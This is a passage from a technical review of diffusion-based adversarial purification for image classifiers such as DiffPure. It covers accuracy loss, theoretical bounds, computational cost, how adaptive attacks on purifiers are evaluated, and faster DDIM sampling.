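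Another of Chen and Lu's experiments is hard to reconcile with their argument. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, DiffPure lowered a classifier's clean accuracy from 81.66% to 61.98%. The loss of nearly 20 points was about three times the loss they measured on CIFAR-10, as one might expect when classes are more alike. But when they replaced the diffusion model with one trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to 81.00%. Similarly, using a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.58% to 94.50%, close to the undefended classifier's 94.78%. If clean accuracy suffers when the diffusion model's training data doesn't match the input, both swaps should have lowered it.

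The most likely explanation is that the swapped models ran at a lower noise level, which Chen and Lu don't report. Robust accuracy fell to 40% on CIFAR-100 and 69% on CIFAR-10, as it would with too little noise. The swapped results are also round numbers, which suggests a test on perhaps 200 images, but even with so few, sampling error couldn't produce a 19-point difference. If the noise level was the same, an accuracy of 94.50% at t* = 0.1 would mean that the noise hides almost nothing a CIFAR-10 classifier needs, and that nearly all of DiffPure's loss comes from the reverse process.

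Chen and Lu compared MAEP with DiffPure only under non-adaptive attacks, which target the classifier and ignore the purifier. MAEP had 88.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and DiffPure had 87.29%. Under a strong adaptive attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy falls to roughly half of that. MAEP's might fall further, since MAEP is deterministic and runs in a single pass, which makes its gradients easy to compute. Its small changes to clean images could also mean that it removes only the kinds of perturbation it was trained on. The comparison shows that a purifier can preserve clean images much better than DiffPure does, but not that it can do so and remain robust to adaptive attacks.

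### The network and solver are imperfect

With an exact score, the reverse process would sample exactly from the possible clean images, but a trained network only approximates the score. The solver's finite steps add errors too, though these are probably small in DiffPure, where shorter steps barely changed robust accuracy. The choice of sampler matters more. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues ran the same diffusion network with a sampler that used only the network's score for noise-free images at every step. Its clean accuracy was 87.36%, 1.7 points below their random reverse process and 3.4 below the deterministic one. Numerical error alone doesn't explain these gaps, because the samplers also differ in how they choose among the possible clean images.

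A network that fitted its training data perfectly would be a bad purifier. Biroli and colleagues show that with the exact score of a finite training set, the reverse process ends on one of the training images once the noise is low enough. A new photograph of a cat would become a training image of another cat, or possibly of a different animal, such as a dog. Purification needs the score of the wider population of images, which nobody can compute exactly.

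Nie and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 limits how far purification can move an image. For a clean image x, a perturbation εₐ and a purified image x̂, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖εₐ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

Here γ is half the integral of β up to t*. The theorem assumes the length of the network's score never exceeds C_s/2. The remaining constant, C_δ = √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/δ)) + 4·log(1/δ)), depends on the number of pixel values d and is close to √(2d) for an image. Dividing the bound by √d gives a typical change per pixel value, which can be compared with measurements.

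At t* = 0.15, the middle term alone permits a typical change of about 0.73. DiffPure's measured PSNR of 25.5 dB corresponds to 0.11, about a seventh of that. Chen and Lu don't say which noise level they used, but even at t* = 0.1 the term would be 0.48. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, the final distance of 3.64 corresponds to a typical change of 0.13 on the scale of −1 to 1, also well below the 0.5 or so that the middle term permits at t* = 0.1.

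The last term, γ · C_s, loosens the bound further. At t* = 0.15 the score of a noised image has a typical size of about 2.1 per pixel value, so this term adds at least another 0.5. The bound then allows a change of more than 1.2. This is more than the typical difference between two unrelated photographs, so DiffPure could replace an image with one from a different class and still satisfy the theorem.

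The bound is so loose because its proof adds the effects of the noise and the network's score as if they pushed the image in the same direction, when the score actually removes most of the noise. The proof first follows the reverse process without the score. This leaves the original image with both the forward noise and the fresh noise from the reverse steps, which together produce the middle term. The proof then adds the largest possible contribution from the score.

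As t* approaches zero, the last two terms of the theorem's bound vanish, so a purifier that adds very little noise can't move an image far. The bound also grows with t*, which is consistent with the fall in clean accuracy that Nie and colleagues measured. But a rising upper bound doesn't prove that the actual change rises, and this one is too loose to predict the size of the change.

The theorem also cannot separate the harm done by an imperfect network from the other causes. It requires only that the score be bounded, so it would hold even for an untrained network. It assumes the reverse process is solved exactly, so it leaves out the solver's errors.

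Even a tight bound on distance would be little help in predicting accuracy. Nie and colleagues' ImageNet attacks changed each pixel value by at most 4/255, or 0.031 on the scale of −1 to 1, and reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to zero. DiffPure typically changes pixel values by more than three times as much but lowers clean accuracy by perhaps 8 points. Purification does less harm because most of its changes hardly affect the predicted class, whereas an attacker chooses the direction that harms the classifier most.

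## How much computation does purifying one image take?

DiffPure runs its diffusion network 100 times to purify a CIFAR-10 image under the usual 8/255 perturbation budget and 150 times for an ImageNet photograph. Purifying one image takes about 4 to 17 seconds on a single graphics processor (GPU), depending on the hardware and noise level, while the classifier alone needs a few hundredths of a second.

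Each count is the noise level, t*, divided by Nie and colleagues' step size of 0.001. Purification takes 75 evaluations at their setting for the smaller ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, t* = 0.075, and 400 or 500 at their settings for the face classifiers.

### Measured times

Nie and colleagues timed single images on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. The last column is the measured time minus the classifier's own time, divided by the number of evaluations.

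| Dataset | t* | Evaluations | Seconds per image | Multiple of classifier's time | Seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 (no purifier) | 0 | 0.055 | 1 | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 50 | 5.12 | 93 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100 | 10.56 | 190 | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 150 | 15.36 | 278 | 0.102 |
| ImageNet | 0 (no purifier) | 0 | 0.062 | 1 | n/a |
| ImageNet | 0.05 | 50 | 5.58 | 90 | 0.110 |
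| ImageNet | 0.1 | 100 | 11.13 | 179 | 0.111 |
| ImageNet | 0.15 | 150 | 17.14 | 276 | 0.114 |

The time grows almost exactly in proportion to t*, as expected when the steps run one after another. Nie and colleagues say this slowness is a major limitation and rules out real-time use. A camera that records 30 frames a second allows 0.033 seconds per frame, less than a third of the time one evaluation takes on this GPU.

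Nguyen and colleagues timed DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier on an H100, which is two GPU generations newer. Lee and Kim's method purifies each image in eight rounds of adding and removing noise. On ImageNet, the first four rounds have 30 steps each, the next two have 50 and the last two have 200, for a total of 620 evaluations. The CIFAR-10 version shortens the last two rounds to 125 steps each and needs 470 evaluations.

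| Purifier, ImageNet images | Evaluations | Seconds per image | Seconds per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 | 0.041 |
| Single round of 200 steps | 200 | 15.88 | 0.079 |
| Eight-round scheme | 620 | 46.98 | 0.076 |

Eight rounds take only three times as long as the single round because most of them are short. Each network evaluation takes nearly twice as long in Lee and Kim's purifier, although both purifiers use the same ImageNet diffusion network in their original papers and should take about the same time per evaluation. Repeated timings vary far too little to explain the difference. Different code or numerical precision could explain it, but Nguyen and colleagues specify neither precision nor batch size. Their timings for their own purifier, NADD, also imply 0.037 seconds per step in one table and about 0.12 in another, so a twofold difference between entries is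 probably weak evidence of a difference between the methods.

The DiffPure entry also uses fewer steps than the defence whose ImageNet accuracy Nie and colleagues reported. That defence used t* = 0.15, so at 0.041 seconds per evaluation it would take 6.2 seconds instead of 4.13. Lee and Kim's eight rounds need 4.1 times as many evaluations as DiffPure at t* = 0.15, whereas the H100 table suggests a factor of 11.

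### Why 276 times the classifier's time is misleading

The V100 times per evaluation are nearly equal for the two datasets, although an ImageNet input has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image and goes through a different diffusion network that does far more arithmetic per image. The amount of arithmetic therefore does not determine the time per evaluation.

The layer sizes of the two networks show how large the difference is. At full resolution, the ImageNet network stores 256 numbers, called channels, for each of its 256 × 256 pixel positions. A single 3 × 3 convolution at that resolution combines 9 × 256 inputs into each of 256 outputs at every position, which takes

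256 × 256 × 9 × 256 × 256 ≈ 38.7 billion

multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition, counted together). A complete pass through ResNet-50 takes about 4.1 billion. One layer of the diffusion network therefore costs as much as nine runs of the classifier, and the network has more than a dozen layers of this size or larger.

Adding up the layers of all four networks gives the following rough totals.

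| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion network, one evaluation | 18 billion | 1,100 billion |
| Classifier, one pass | 5.2 billion (WideResNet-28-10) | 4.1 billion (ResNet-50) |
| Classifier passes equal to one evaluation | 3.5 | 270 |
| Classifier passes equal to purifying one image | 350 (t* = 0.1) | 40,000 (t* = 0.15) |
| Measured multiple of the classifier's time | 190 | 276 |

On ImageNet, purification takes about 40,000 times as much arithmetic as classification but only 276 times as long. A classifier working on one small image leaves a GPU mostly idle, because the computer issues instructions for each layer separately and the GPU finishes many of them before the next ones arrive. Most of the classifier's 0.062 seconds is therefore waiting time that a much larger workload would also incur. A diffusion evaluation keeps the same V100 much busier, performing about 150 times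 as many operations per second.

The multiple of 276 is a fair measure of how much longer one user waits for one photograph, but it understates how many more GPUs a busy service would need. Such a service would process images in batches, which would cut the classifier's time per image far more than the purifier's and raise the multiple towards 40,000. On CIFAR-10, the multiple would rise much less, from 190 to perhaps 350, because the diffusion network and the classifier are closer in size.

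The multiples are much lower for a larger classifier. The most accurate model in PyTorch's list is a large vision transformer that takes about 1,000 billion multiply-adds per image. One diffusion evaluation takes about as much computation as one classification by that model, so DiffPure's 150 evaluations multiply the arithmetic by about 160 instead of 40,000.

Even a purifier that evaluated the diffusion network only once would raise the time for one ImageNet photograph on the V100 from 0.062 to about 0.17 seconds, nearly three times as long. The protected ResNet-50 would need about 270 times as much arithmetic as the classifier alone. Reducing the number of steps can't remove this extra computation, because it comes from the size of the diffusion network.

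### What multiplies the cost

Lee and Kim's full defence runs its eight-round procedure ten times with fresh noise and combines the ten classifications, which brings the total to 6,200 evaluations for an ImageNet photograph and 4,700 for a CIFAR-10 image. The H100 time of 46.98 seconds apparently covers only one of the ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues took the accuracy of this defence from Lee and Kim's paper, so their comparison probably pairs the accuracy of ten combined runs with the running time of one.

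In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment at t* = 0.2, Lee and Kim found that voting over 40 draws raised clean accuracy by about 8 points over a single draw. How much longer the user waits depends on the GPU's spare capacity. A V100 takes about as long to evaluate the small CIFAR-10 network once as it does the ImageNet network, which does 60 times the arithmetic, so it could probably process several dozen CIFAR-10 draws together with little delay. Each ImageNet draw uses much more of the GPU, so running ten together would lengthen the wait. On both datasets, the eight rounds must run one after another because each starts from the output of the one before.

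Some purifiers also add computation to each step. GDMP, a defence that Lee and Kim re-evaluated, runs four rounds of 36 steps and guides every step with the gradient of a distance between the image in progress and a noised copy of the input. The distance depends directly on the pixels, so its gradient takes a few operations per pixel and no additional network pass. The 144 network evaluations therefore account for nearly all of GDMP's computation.

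Guidance takes more computation when the gradient has to pass through a network. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward one, so guidance from a classifier adds the equivalent of about three forward passes through the classifier to each step. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this is about 1% of the computation in one diffusion network evaluation, but with WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 it nearly doubles the computation per step. If the classifier is applied to the diffusion network's estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy image, the gradient has to pass through the diffusion network too, and the step takes about three times as much computation as an unguided one.

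In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) add a second trained purifier, which requires one extra forward pass at every reverse step. It predicts a version of the image that the classifier should label with more confidence, and the step moves partly toward this prediction. Another version of their defence follows two diffusion paths, which roughly doubles the number of diffusion evaluations. The researchers accept the extra computation deliberately, because an adaptive attacker has to repeat it many times.

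### Memory and batches

A reverse process of 150 steps needs no more memory than a single step, because after each step the purifier keeps only the new image and discards the network's intermediate results. Only someone who wants gradients through the whole process, such as an attacker, has to store or recompute those results for every step.

The ImageNet diffusion model has about 550 million parameters, which take up 2.2 GB in 32-bit precision, compared with 0.1 GB for ResNet-50. A modern data-centre GPU has ample room for them, and the network's intermediate results limit batch size more than its parameters do. The network saves the outputs of its early layers and feeds them into later layers at the same resolution. One full-resolution output takes 67 MB per image, and all the saved outputs together take nearly 0.3 GB. A batch of 100 images therefore needs almost 30 GB for the saved outputs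 alone, or half that in 16-bit precision.

Batches of this size are probably large enough to keep a GPU fully occupied, and beyond that point a larger batch only delays the results for every image in it. The gain from batching thus depends on how much of the GPU's capacity a single image leaves unused, which for CIFAR-10 is nearly all of it. At 10.56 seconds each, purifying a million CIFAR-10 images one by one on a V100 would take 122 days. If a batch of 60 took about as long as a single ImageNet photograph with the same number of steps, the job would take a little over two days.

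### One million photographs

The table below estimates the cost of purifying a million ImageNet photographs on one H100. The first four rows are based on the measured times per evaluation multiplied by the number of evaluations, assuming that the GPU handles one photograph, and one draw, at a time. The last row is based instead on the number of operations DiffPure needs, about 330 trillion per photograph, counting each multiply-add as two. It also depends on the assumption that large batches let the GPU sustain 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its rated 16-bit speed. The rental price of $2 per GPU-hour is also an assumption, chosen to make the amounts easy to rescale.

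| System | Evaluations per image | Seconds per image | GPU-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.15, at 0.041 s per evaluation | 150 | 6.2 | 72 | $3,400 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.15, at 0.079 s per evaluation | 150 | 11.9 | 138 | $6,600 |
| Eight rounds, one draw | 620 | 47 | 544 | $26,000 |
| Eight rounds, ten draws | 6,200 | 470 | 5,400 | $261,000 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.15, large batches | 150 | 0.8 | 10 | $460 |

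At the same assumed speed, ResNet-50 would need about 20 seconds of computing time to classify all million photographs, less than it would take to read the files from disk. Adding even the batched version of DiffPure would raise the total to more than nine days.

At $460 per million photographs, purifying one costs about a twentieth of a cent, which is affordable for a service that checks a few thousand uploads a day. A platform that receives a hundred million photographs a day would need about 950 H100s running continuously, or around 7,200 if each processed one photograph at a time at the faster measured speed. More GPUs would not shorten the wait for a single photograph, which is about six seconds on an H100.

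## How does the cost of purification affect the measurement of robustness?

Testing DiffPure thoroughly takes thousands of times as much computation as running it. The shortcuts researchers took to save computation made the defence look much more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, estimates of its robust accuracy fell from above 70% to about 45% as the attacks improved.

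An adaptive attack builds its perturbation over many iterations. At each one, the attacker needs the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the pixels of the input, which gives the direction of the most harmful small change. The purifier comes before the classifier, so this gradient has to pass back through every reverse step. It also varies with the purifier's random noise, so attackers average it over several purifications of the same image. Lee and Kim used 200 iterations on CIFAR-10 with 20 random runs in each. For a purifier with 100 network evaluations, that makes

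200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000

forward evaluations per image. The backward passes take about twice as much arithmetic again, which brings the total to the equivalent of 1.2 million forward evaluations. Purifying the image takes 100.

Memory is a tighter limit than computation. A backward pass needs the network's intermediate results from the forward pass, and the simplest method stores those from all 100 evaluations at once. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 reverse steps into 40 GB of GPU memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) avoided this limit by saving only the image after each step, then rerunning the steps one at a time, from last to first, to recover the other intermediate results. A saved CIFAR-10 image takes up about 12 kilobytes, so memory use stayed almost constant even for 1,000 steps. However, rerunning every step raises the computation for the attack on DiffPure to the equivalent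 of 1.6 million forward evaluations per image.

Lee and Kim report that an experiment with only 30 evaluations per purification takes almost ten days on one A100 GPU. At the same rate, 100 evaluations would take about 33 days, or 44 with recomputation. If the experiment covers their usual 512 images, 44 days is about two hours per image. This computing time is a bigger obstacle for evaluators than for attackers, because an evaluator needs hundreds of images to estimate accuracy, while an attacker may need only one.

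### Cheaper gradients

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method. It treats the reverse process as a continuous path governed by a differential equation, and finds the gradient by solving a second equation along the same path. It needs little memory because the solver doesn't store the network's intermediate results. In theory the gradient is exact, but a computer must solve both equations in finite steps, and numerical errors accumulate. An attack that follows an inaccurate gradient can miss perturbations that would have fooled the system.

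Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise as the full defence in fewer steps. The attacker back-propagates through the surrogate and then tries the resulting image on the full defence. The gradient is exact for the surrogate but only approximate for the full defence, so some perturbations that work on the surrogate fail on the full defence.

The table gives Lee and Kim's results for DiffPure and a deterministic version of it, both at t* = 0.1 with a WideResNet-28-10. They used the same PGD+EOT attack throughout and changed only the source of the gradient.

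| Defence | Reverse steps in defence | Source of gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93% |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12% |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84% |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Adjoint method | 70.47% |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Surrogate, 4 steps | 36.41% |
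| Deterministic version | 10 | Back-propagation through all 10 steps | 35.96% |

Direct back-propagation lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy by 27.5 points, even though it covered only 20 of the 100 steps. The comparison is cleaner for the deterministic version, because Lee and Kim could back-propagate through the whole defence. Replacing the adjoint gradient with the full gradient in that version lowered robust accuracy by 34.5 points.

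The adjoint method also hid most of DiffPure's 11-point advantage over the deterministic version, making it look like only 4 points.

For DiffPure, robust accuracy kept falling as the surrogate became more detailed, so even 46.84% could be too high. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) ran the more computationally intensive test, with 200 iterations, 20 random runs and gradients through all 100 steps, and measured 45.83%. It compared this with earlier results for the larger WideResNet-70-16, on which Lee and Kim's surrogate attack had given 51.13%. If *ADBM* used that classifier too, the surrogate attack's figure was about 5 points too high. Doubling the random runs gave 45.64%, and doubling the iterations gave 46.16%, so more computation would probably not have made this particular attack stronger.

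### Fewer images and iterations

Evaluators can also save time by testing fewer images. Kang and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10, almost exactly Lee and Kim's result. They back-propagated through every step and added a second objective at intermediate steps, because gradients can vanish or explode over so many steps. All nine robust accuracies that they report for their attack on DiffPure are whole multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested only 64 images. The standard error with that few images is about 6 points, so the close agreement with Lee and Kim is partly luck. The result supports a true value near 47%, but it is too imprecise to show whether their attack is stronger than Lee and Kim's.

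A small test set makes a result less precise without favouring the attack or the defence, unless the images are unusually easy or hard. Using fewer attack iterations favours the defence, because the attack may stop before it finds a perturbation that works. On ImageNet, Lee and Kim attacked purifiers for 20 iterations instead of 200. They measured 38.71% robust accuracy for DiffPure with a ResNet-50 at 4/255, while Kang and colleagues measured 28.13%. If Kang and colleagues again used 64 images, the gap is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance, but a shorter attack would also be expected to give a higher robust accuracy. Robust accuracies on ImageNet are generally less certain than those on CIFAR-10, because each network evaluation takes about 60 times as much arithmetic.

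### Averaging over random runs

Averaging gradients over random runs can weaken an attack. One purification of a cat image may be easy to push towards "dog" and another towards "frog", and the average of the two gradients may work poorly for both. Wang, Fu and colleagues therefore designed the attack in *DiffHammer* to concentrate on runs that share a weakness. In their CIFAR-10 tests with a WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 58.61% with adjoint gradients, 52.73% under ordinary PGD and 42.54% under their own attack.

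These tests used a shortened DiffPure with 20 reverse steps, and the attack used a 10-step surrogate. The shorter defence may be weaker, so the result doesn't show that the new attack would beat Li and colleagues' full-gradient test of the 100-step version. Wang and colleagues also saved time by back-propagating through only one of the ten purifications in each iteration. When they used the gradients of all ten, robust accuracy fell by another 3.5 points, to about 39%.

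| Evaluation of DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Source of gradient | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | 70.64% | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | 20-step surrogate | 46.84% | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | All steps | 46.88% | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | All steps | not tested | 45.83% (probably this classifier) |
| Wang and colleagues | 10-step surrogate, 20-step defence | not tested | 42.54% |

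Errors in the attack code may have inflated some of these figures. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report faults in all the earlier programs they examined that recompute steps. In some, rounding could make the program rerun a step at a slightly different time t, so the gradient belonged to a slightly different calculation. They also found that Wang and colleagues' code implemented the surrogate method incorrectly. AutoAttack did much better on CIFAR-10 than in earlier evaluations when they ran it with their own code and up to 128 random runs per iteration. Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack weaker than PGD+EOT against DiffPure, with a robust accuracy of 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD+EOT. Poor gradients may have contributed to that ranking as much as the attacks themselves.

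### When the attacker can try again

Most evaluations purify each finished adversarial image once and record whether the classifier gets it right. But the defence is random, so an attacker who fails can submit the same image again. If an image has a 20% chance of fooling the system each time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Wang and colleagues purified every attacked image ten times and measured both the average accuracy and the share of images classified correctly all ten times. For DiffPure, the average was 42.54% and the stricter measure was 22.66%. The stricter measure also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 90.98% to 76.56%, because purification makes the classifier misclassify nearly a quarter of them at least once in ten runs. The attack therefore lowers accuracy by 54 points on the strict measure and 48 on the average. Comparing 22.66%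 with the usual clean accuracy of about 91% would overstate the attack's effect by including errors that purification causes even without an attack.

Kassis and colleagues used a similar measure and reported that robustness fell below 17.19%. The roughly 0% figure in their introduction comes from a different attack, which makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, so it isn't comparable with the results at 8/255. They also found that a majority vote over several purifications restored some robustness against ordinary attacks.

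One fresh run on each of 512 images gives an unbiased estimate of average robust accuracy, with a standard error of about 2 points, so Kassis and colleagues are only partly right to call single-run tests statistically invalid. One run is not enough to detect that a particular image has a 20% chance of fooling the system. Single-run results are therefore suitable for comparing purifiers when an attacker has only one attempt, but they overstate robustness for a login system or a spam filter that lets people try repeatedly.

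### Comparing fast and slow purifiers

A weak attack can make a harmful change to a purifier look harmless. GDMP, which purifies in four rounds of 36 steps, uses guidance to keep its output close to the input. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of closeness, mean squared error and SSIM. They first used BPDA, the weaker attack, and then PGD+EOT with gradients from a surrogate that takes six steps per round.

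| Guidance | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, BPDA | Robust accuracy, PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

SSIM guidance raises clean accuracy by 6 points. It lowers robust accuracy by about 1 point when measured with BPDA, but by almost 32 points under the stronger attack. The true loss may be larger still, because Kassis and colleagues say that all earlier attack programs left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

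The same risk applies to any method that makes purification faster. A speed-up is an improvement only if the faster purifier keeps its robust accuracy when evaluators attack it with gradients computed through all its reverse steps and averaged over many random runs. They also need to test the slower purifier the same way.

Fewer steps greatly reduce the computation this test requires. With 200 iterations and 20 random runs, a five-step purifier needs 20,000 forward evaluations per image instead of 400,000, and all five steps fit in memory without recomputation. Researchers can therefore test a fast purifier thoroughly, but may rely on an older, more favorable figure for the slow one. Suppose a fast purifier has 42% robust accuracy under full gradients. Its speed seems to have lowered robust accuracy by 29 points if the comparison is with the 71.29% that Nie and colleagues reported for DiffPure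 on WideResNet-70-16, but by only about 4 points if it is with Li and colleagues' 45.83%.

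## Can the reverse process run in fewer steps?

On CIFAR-10, five reverse steps protect a classifier about as well as DiffPure's 100, with no greater loss of clean accuracy, if the sampler adds no noise of its own and the defender raises the noise level slightly. There is much less evidence for ImageNet.

### How DDIM skips steps

The DDIM sampler can move from a time t to any earlier time s in one update. The network predicts the noise ε̂ in the current image, which gives an estimate of the clean image:

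x̂₀ = (x(t) − √(1 − α(t)) · ε̂) / √α(t)

The sampler then puts the same predicted noise back at the lower strength that belongs to time s:

x(s) = √α(s) · x̂₀ + √(1 − α(s)) · ε̂

In these formulas, t and s don't have to be adjacent time steps. With evenly spaced times, a five-step run from t* = 0.1 evaluates the network at 0.1, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 and ends at 0. The network needs no retraining, because it has already learned to predict noise at all of these times.

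Take one pixel value of 0.5 and suppose the forward process draws noise of exactly one standard deviation. At t = 0.1 the noised value is 0.947 × 0.5 + 0.322 × 1 = 0.795. Suppose the network underestimates the noise and predicts 0.8. The estimate of the clean pixel is then (0.795 − 0.322 × 0.8)/0.947 = 0.568. At s = 0.08 the image keeps 96.5% of its contrast and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.263, so the update gives

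0.965 × 0.568 + 0.263 × 0.8 = 0.758

The pixel has moved only from 0.795 to 0.758, although the network had already estimated a value of 0.568 for the end of the path. At 0.08 the network makes a new prediction, which can correct the first.

A DDIM update from timestep t to an earlier timestep s would be exact if the predicted noise stayed constant between them, however far apart they are. Its error therefore depends on how much the prediction changes over that interval. At DiffPure's low noise levels, most of the image is still visible, so the prediction probably changes little.

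A DDPM sampler replaces part of the predicted noise with a fresh random draw z:

x(s) = √α(s) · x̂₀ + √(1 − α(s) − σ²) · ε̂ + σ · z

where σ² = (1 − α(s))/(1 − α(t)) · (1 − α(t)/α(s)). Setting σ to zero turns this back into DDIM. For a stride of 0.001, the fresh draw makes up about 2% of the noise variance at s. For the stride from 0.1 to 0.08 it makes up 36%, and the next prediction has to deal with noise that the network has never seen. The shorter the run, the fewer chances remain to remove it.

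DiffPure's update approximates this formula, but the approximation works only for small steps. Over the same long step, it moves the example pixel to 0.708 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.204, compared with 0.157 under the formula. The result is typically between 0.50 and 0.91.

### What happened to DiffPure with fewer steps

Li and colleagues ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 with both samplers and different numbers of reverse steps. They attacked each version using gradients computed through all its steps, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

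| Sampler and measure | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM, clean accuracy | 92.38% | 92.18% | 93.50% |
| DDIM, robust accuracy | 42.16% | 41.02% | 41.21% |
| DDPM, clean accuracy | 68.75% | 84.77% | 90.49% |
| DDPM, robust accuracy | 31.25% | 41.02% | 45.83% |

With DDIM, reducing the steps from 100 to five lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points, or about six of the 512 test images, and any change in robust accuracy was within the sampling error. With DDPM, the same reduction lowered clean accuracy by almost 22 points and robust accuracy by almost 15.

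These runs probably used a WideResNet-70-16, whose accuracy without a purifier is 97.02%. If so, the clean-accuracy loss is 6.5 points for the 100-step DDPM sampler and 4.6 points for five DDIM steps. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, purifying and classifying one image took 4.42 seconds with 100 steps and 0.248 seconds with five. That is 18 times faster, but still about seven times too slow for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

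Numerical error, rather than randomness, seems to cause the DDPM sampler's collapse in accuracy. If the exact DDPM formula goes to t = 0 in one step, σ is zero and the result is identical to DDIM's. But with a single step, Li and colleagues measured 17.58% clean accuracy for DDPM and 91.80% for DDIM. Their DDPM sampler must therefore follow a different rule, probably DiffPure's small-step update with longer steps. They treat the two rules as interchangeable, which is reasonable for 100 steps.

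A calculation supports this explanation. Suppose the network were perfect and always identified the clean image, so that any noise left at the end came from the update rule alone. With DiffPure's update, including its random draw on the last step, the leftover noise would have these standard deviations on the pixel scale of −1 to 1:

| Reverse steps | Leftover noise with a perfect network | Measured clean accuracy, DDPM |
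|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 90.49% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 84.77% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 68.75% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 29.10% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 17.58% |

With five steps, the classifier would receive an image whose noise is about twice the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel. With one step, the output would be noisier than the purifier's starting image, which had noise of 0.32. Leaving out the last random draw would help only partly, since the five-step version would still end with noise of 0.09.

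The ablation is therefore weak evidence about DDPM samplers that use the correct formula for long strides. Lee and Kim measured 44.77% robust accuracy for a DDPM defence at the same noise level. They used five steps in most experiments of this kind. If they did so here, their sampler lost far less accuracy than the one that fell to 31.25%. The classifiers and attacks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

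Lee and Kim also varied the number of steps in three experiments on CIFAR-10. In one, they kept the attacker's surrogate at five steps while the defence used between one step and the maximum. In another, the attacker and defender used the same number, from one to 20. In both, more steps improved robust accuracy, and DDPM gained more than DDIM. They present these results in charts, so only the trends are available.

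Using a fixed surrogate can exaggerate the benefit of extra steps. As the defence gets longer, a five-step surrogate resembles it less, and the attack weakens for that reason alone. Matching the surrogate's step count to the defence's removes this problem, so the gain for DDPM up to 20 steps is probably real. For DDIM, Li and colleagues' flat results are more convincing because they back-propagated through the entire defence, even at 100 steps.

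The third experiment kept the defence at its maximum length and varied the number of steps the attacker used. More steps made the attack slightly stronger at first, but at t* = 0.2 additional steps could weaken it. Lee and Kim had suggested that a short surrogate smooths out some of the randomness of a long reverse process, which might explain the weaker attacks.

### Does the sampler's noise protect the classifier?

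Dropping the random draws reduces robust accuracy much less than it appeared to in 2022. That year, Nie and colleagues measured much higher robust accuracy with a random sampler than with a deterministic one. They attributed the gap to the randomness, since an attacker can exploit a deterministic path more easily. But they relied on adjoint gradients, and better attacks have closed most of the gap.

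| Test at t* = 0.1, CIFAR-10 | Random sampler | Deterministic sampler | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, adjoint gradients | 70.64% | 39.86% | 30.8 |
| Lee and Kim, 100 random or 10 deterministic steps | 46.84% | 35.96% | 10.9 |
| Lee and Kim, separate comparison of samplers | 44.77% | 37.15% | 7.6 |
| Li and colleagues, 100 steps, full gradients | 45.83% | 41.21% | 4.6 |

Almost all of the change comes from the random sampler. For the deterministic sampler, Nie and colleagues' result is within two points of the result from Li and colleagues' much more compute-intensive test. Adjoint gradients may still be unreliable for deterministic samplers, because Lee and Kim measured 70.47% with them on a ten-step version. Ten steps may be too coarse for the second equation that the adjoint method has to solve.

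A gap of 4.6 points on 512 images could be partly chance, but the random sampler did better in every test at this noise level. The advantage disappears at t* = 0.2, where Lee and Kim measured 50.43% for DDPM and 51.29% for DDIM, attacking each with gradients from its own sampler.

They also attacked each defence with gradients from the other sampler. At t* = 0.1, the DDPM defence kept 46.68% accuracy against gradients from DDIM, only 1.9 points more than against gradients from DDPM. An attacker can therefore find most of the harmful perturbations without modelling the random draws of the reverse process, so those draws do little to hide the gradient.

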